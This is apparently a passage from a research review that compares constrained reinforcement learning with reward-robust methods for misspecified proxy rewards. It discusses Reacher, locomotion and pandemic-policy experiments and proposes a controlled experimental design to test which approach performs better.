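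In one control task, Reacher, Liu, Summa and colleagues change the reward at test time. A simulated arm learns to reach a target, which they then move to a random place. Their method with projected rewards kept a higher return than the ordinary regularised method as the target moved further away. In the locomotion tasks, where the reward changes during training instead, performance fell most in HalfCheetah and Walker2d under both methods. Like the experiments of Gadot and co-authors with varying penalty zones, these experiments compare methods for uncertain rewards, without a cost limit.

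### Comparing a limit with a reward set

The two runs by Liu and colleagues show that their algorithms can be implemented and that the tracked quantities settle. The correlated-proxy experiments support the stronger claim that a suitable reward set can improve the true reward on tasks where the proxy fails. The grid and Mountain Car experiments with uncertain dynamics give similar support for robust limits in constrained reinforcement learning. But none of these experiments compares a constrained method with a reward-robust one on the same task, so they can't show which to use, or whether treating the two as one problem leads to better policies.

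Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained RL merely moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. This is partly right, because a limit can't protect against a harm that nobody has named. But a correlation set also requires the designer to specify a base policy and a correlation r, and r is hard to estimate when the true reward is hidden. In the pandemic task, a designer who knows that the proxy ignores political cost may find it easier to limit that cost than to guess r.

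That task would suit a direct comparison between a policy that maximises the proxy under a limit on political cost and one that maximises the worst case over correlated rewards. Only the first policy has information about political cost, so a third should maximise the worst case over the linear reward set with political cost among its features. All three should start from the same base policy and have the same training budget, and the researchers should choose r and the limit without looking at the true reward.

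The test conditions would separate the kinds of error. In the first, the proxy's only error is that it omits the political cost. In the second, the proxy is also wrong about infections, and in the third, the political cost is 20% higher than the estimate used in training. For each final policy, the researchers would report the true reward, the worst-case return over a common set of rewards, the average violation of the limit and the share of individual runs that exceed it. The constrained policy should do well in the first condition and is likely to exceed its limit in the third. The reward-robust policies are not subject to a limit, so their average political cost matters as much as their return.

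A test of the unified view would pit a fourth policy against one adversary that chooses the reward, the cost and the multiplier together. This policy should be compared with a simpler one that has the same cost limit and an ordinary KL penalty, which already gives some protection against reward errors. If the fourth policy stayed within the cost limit and earned more true reward than the simpler one when both the proxy reward and the cost estimate were wrong, the unified view would have practical value beyond its notation.
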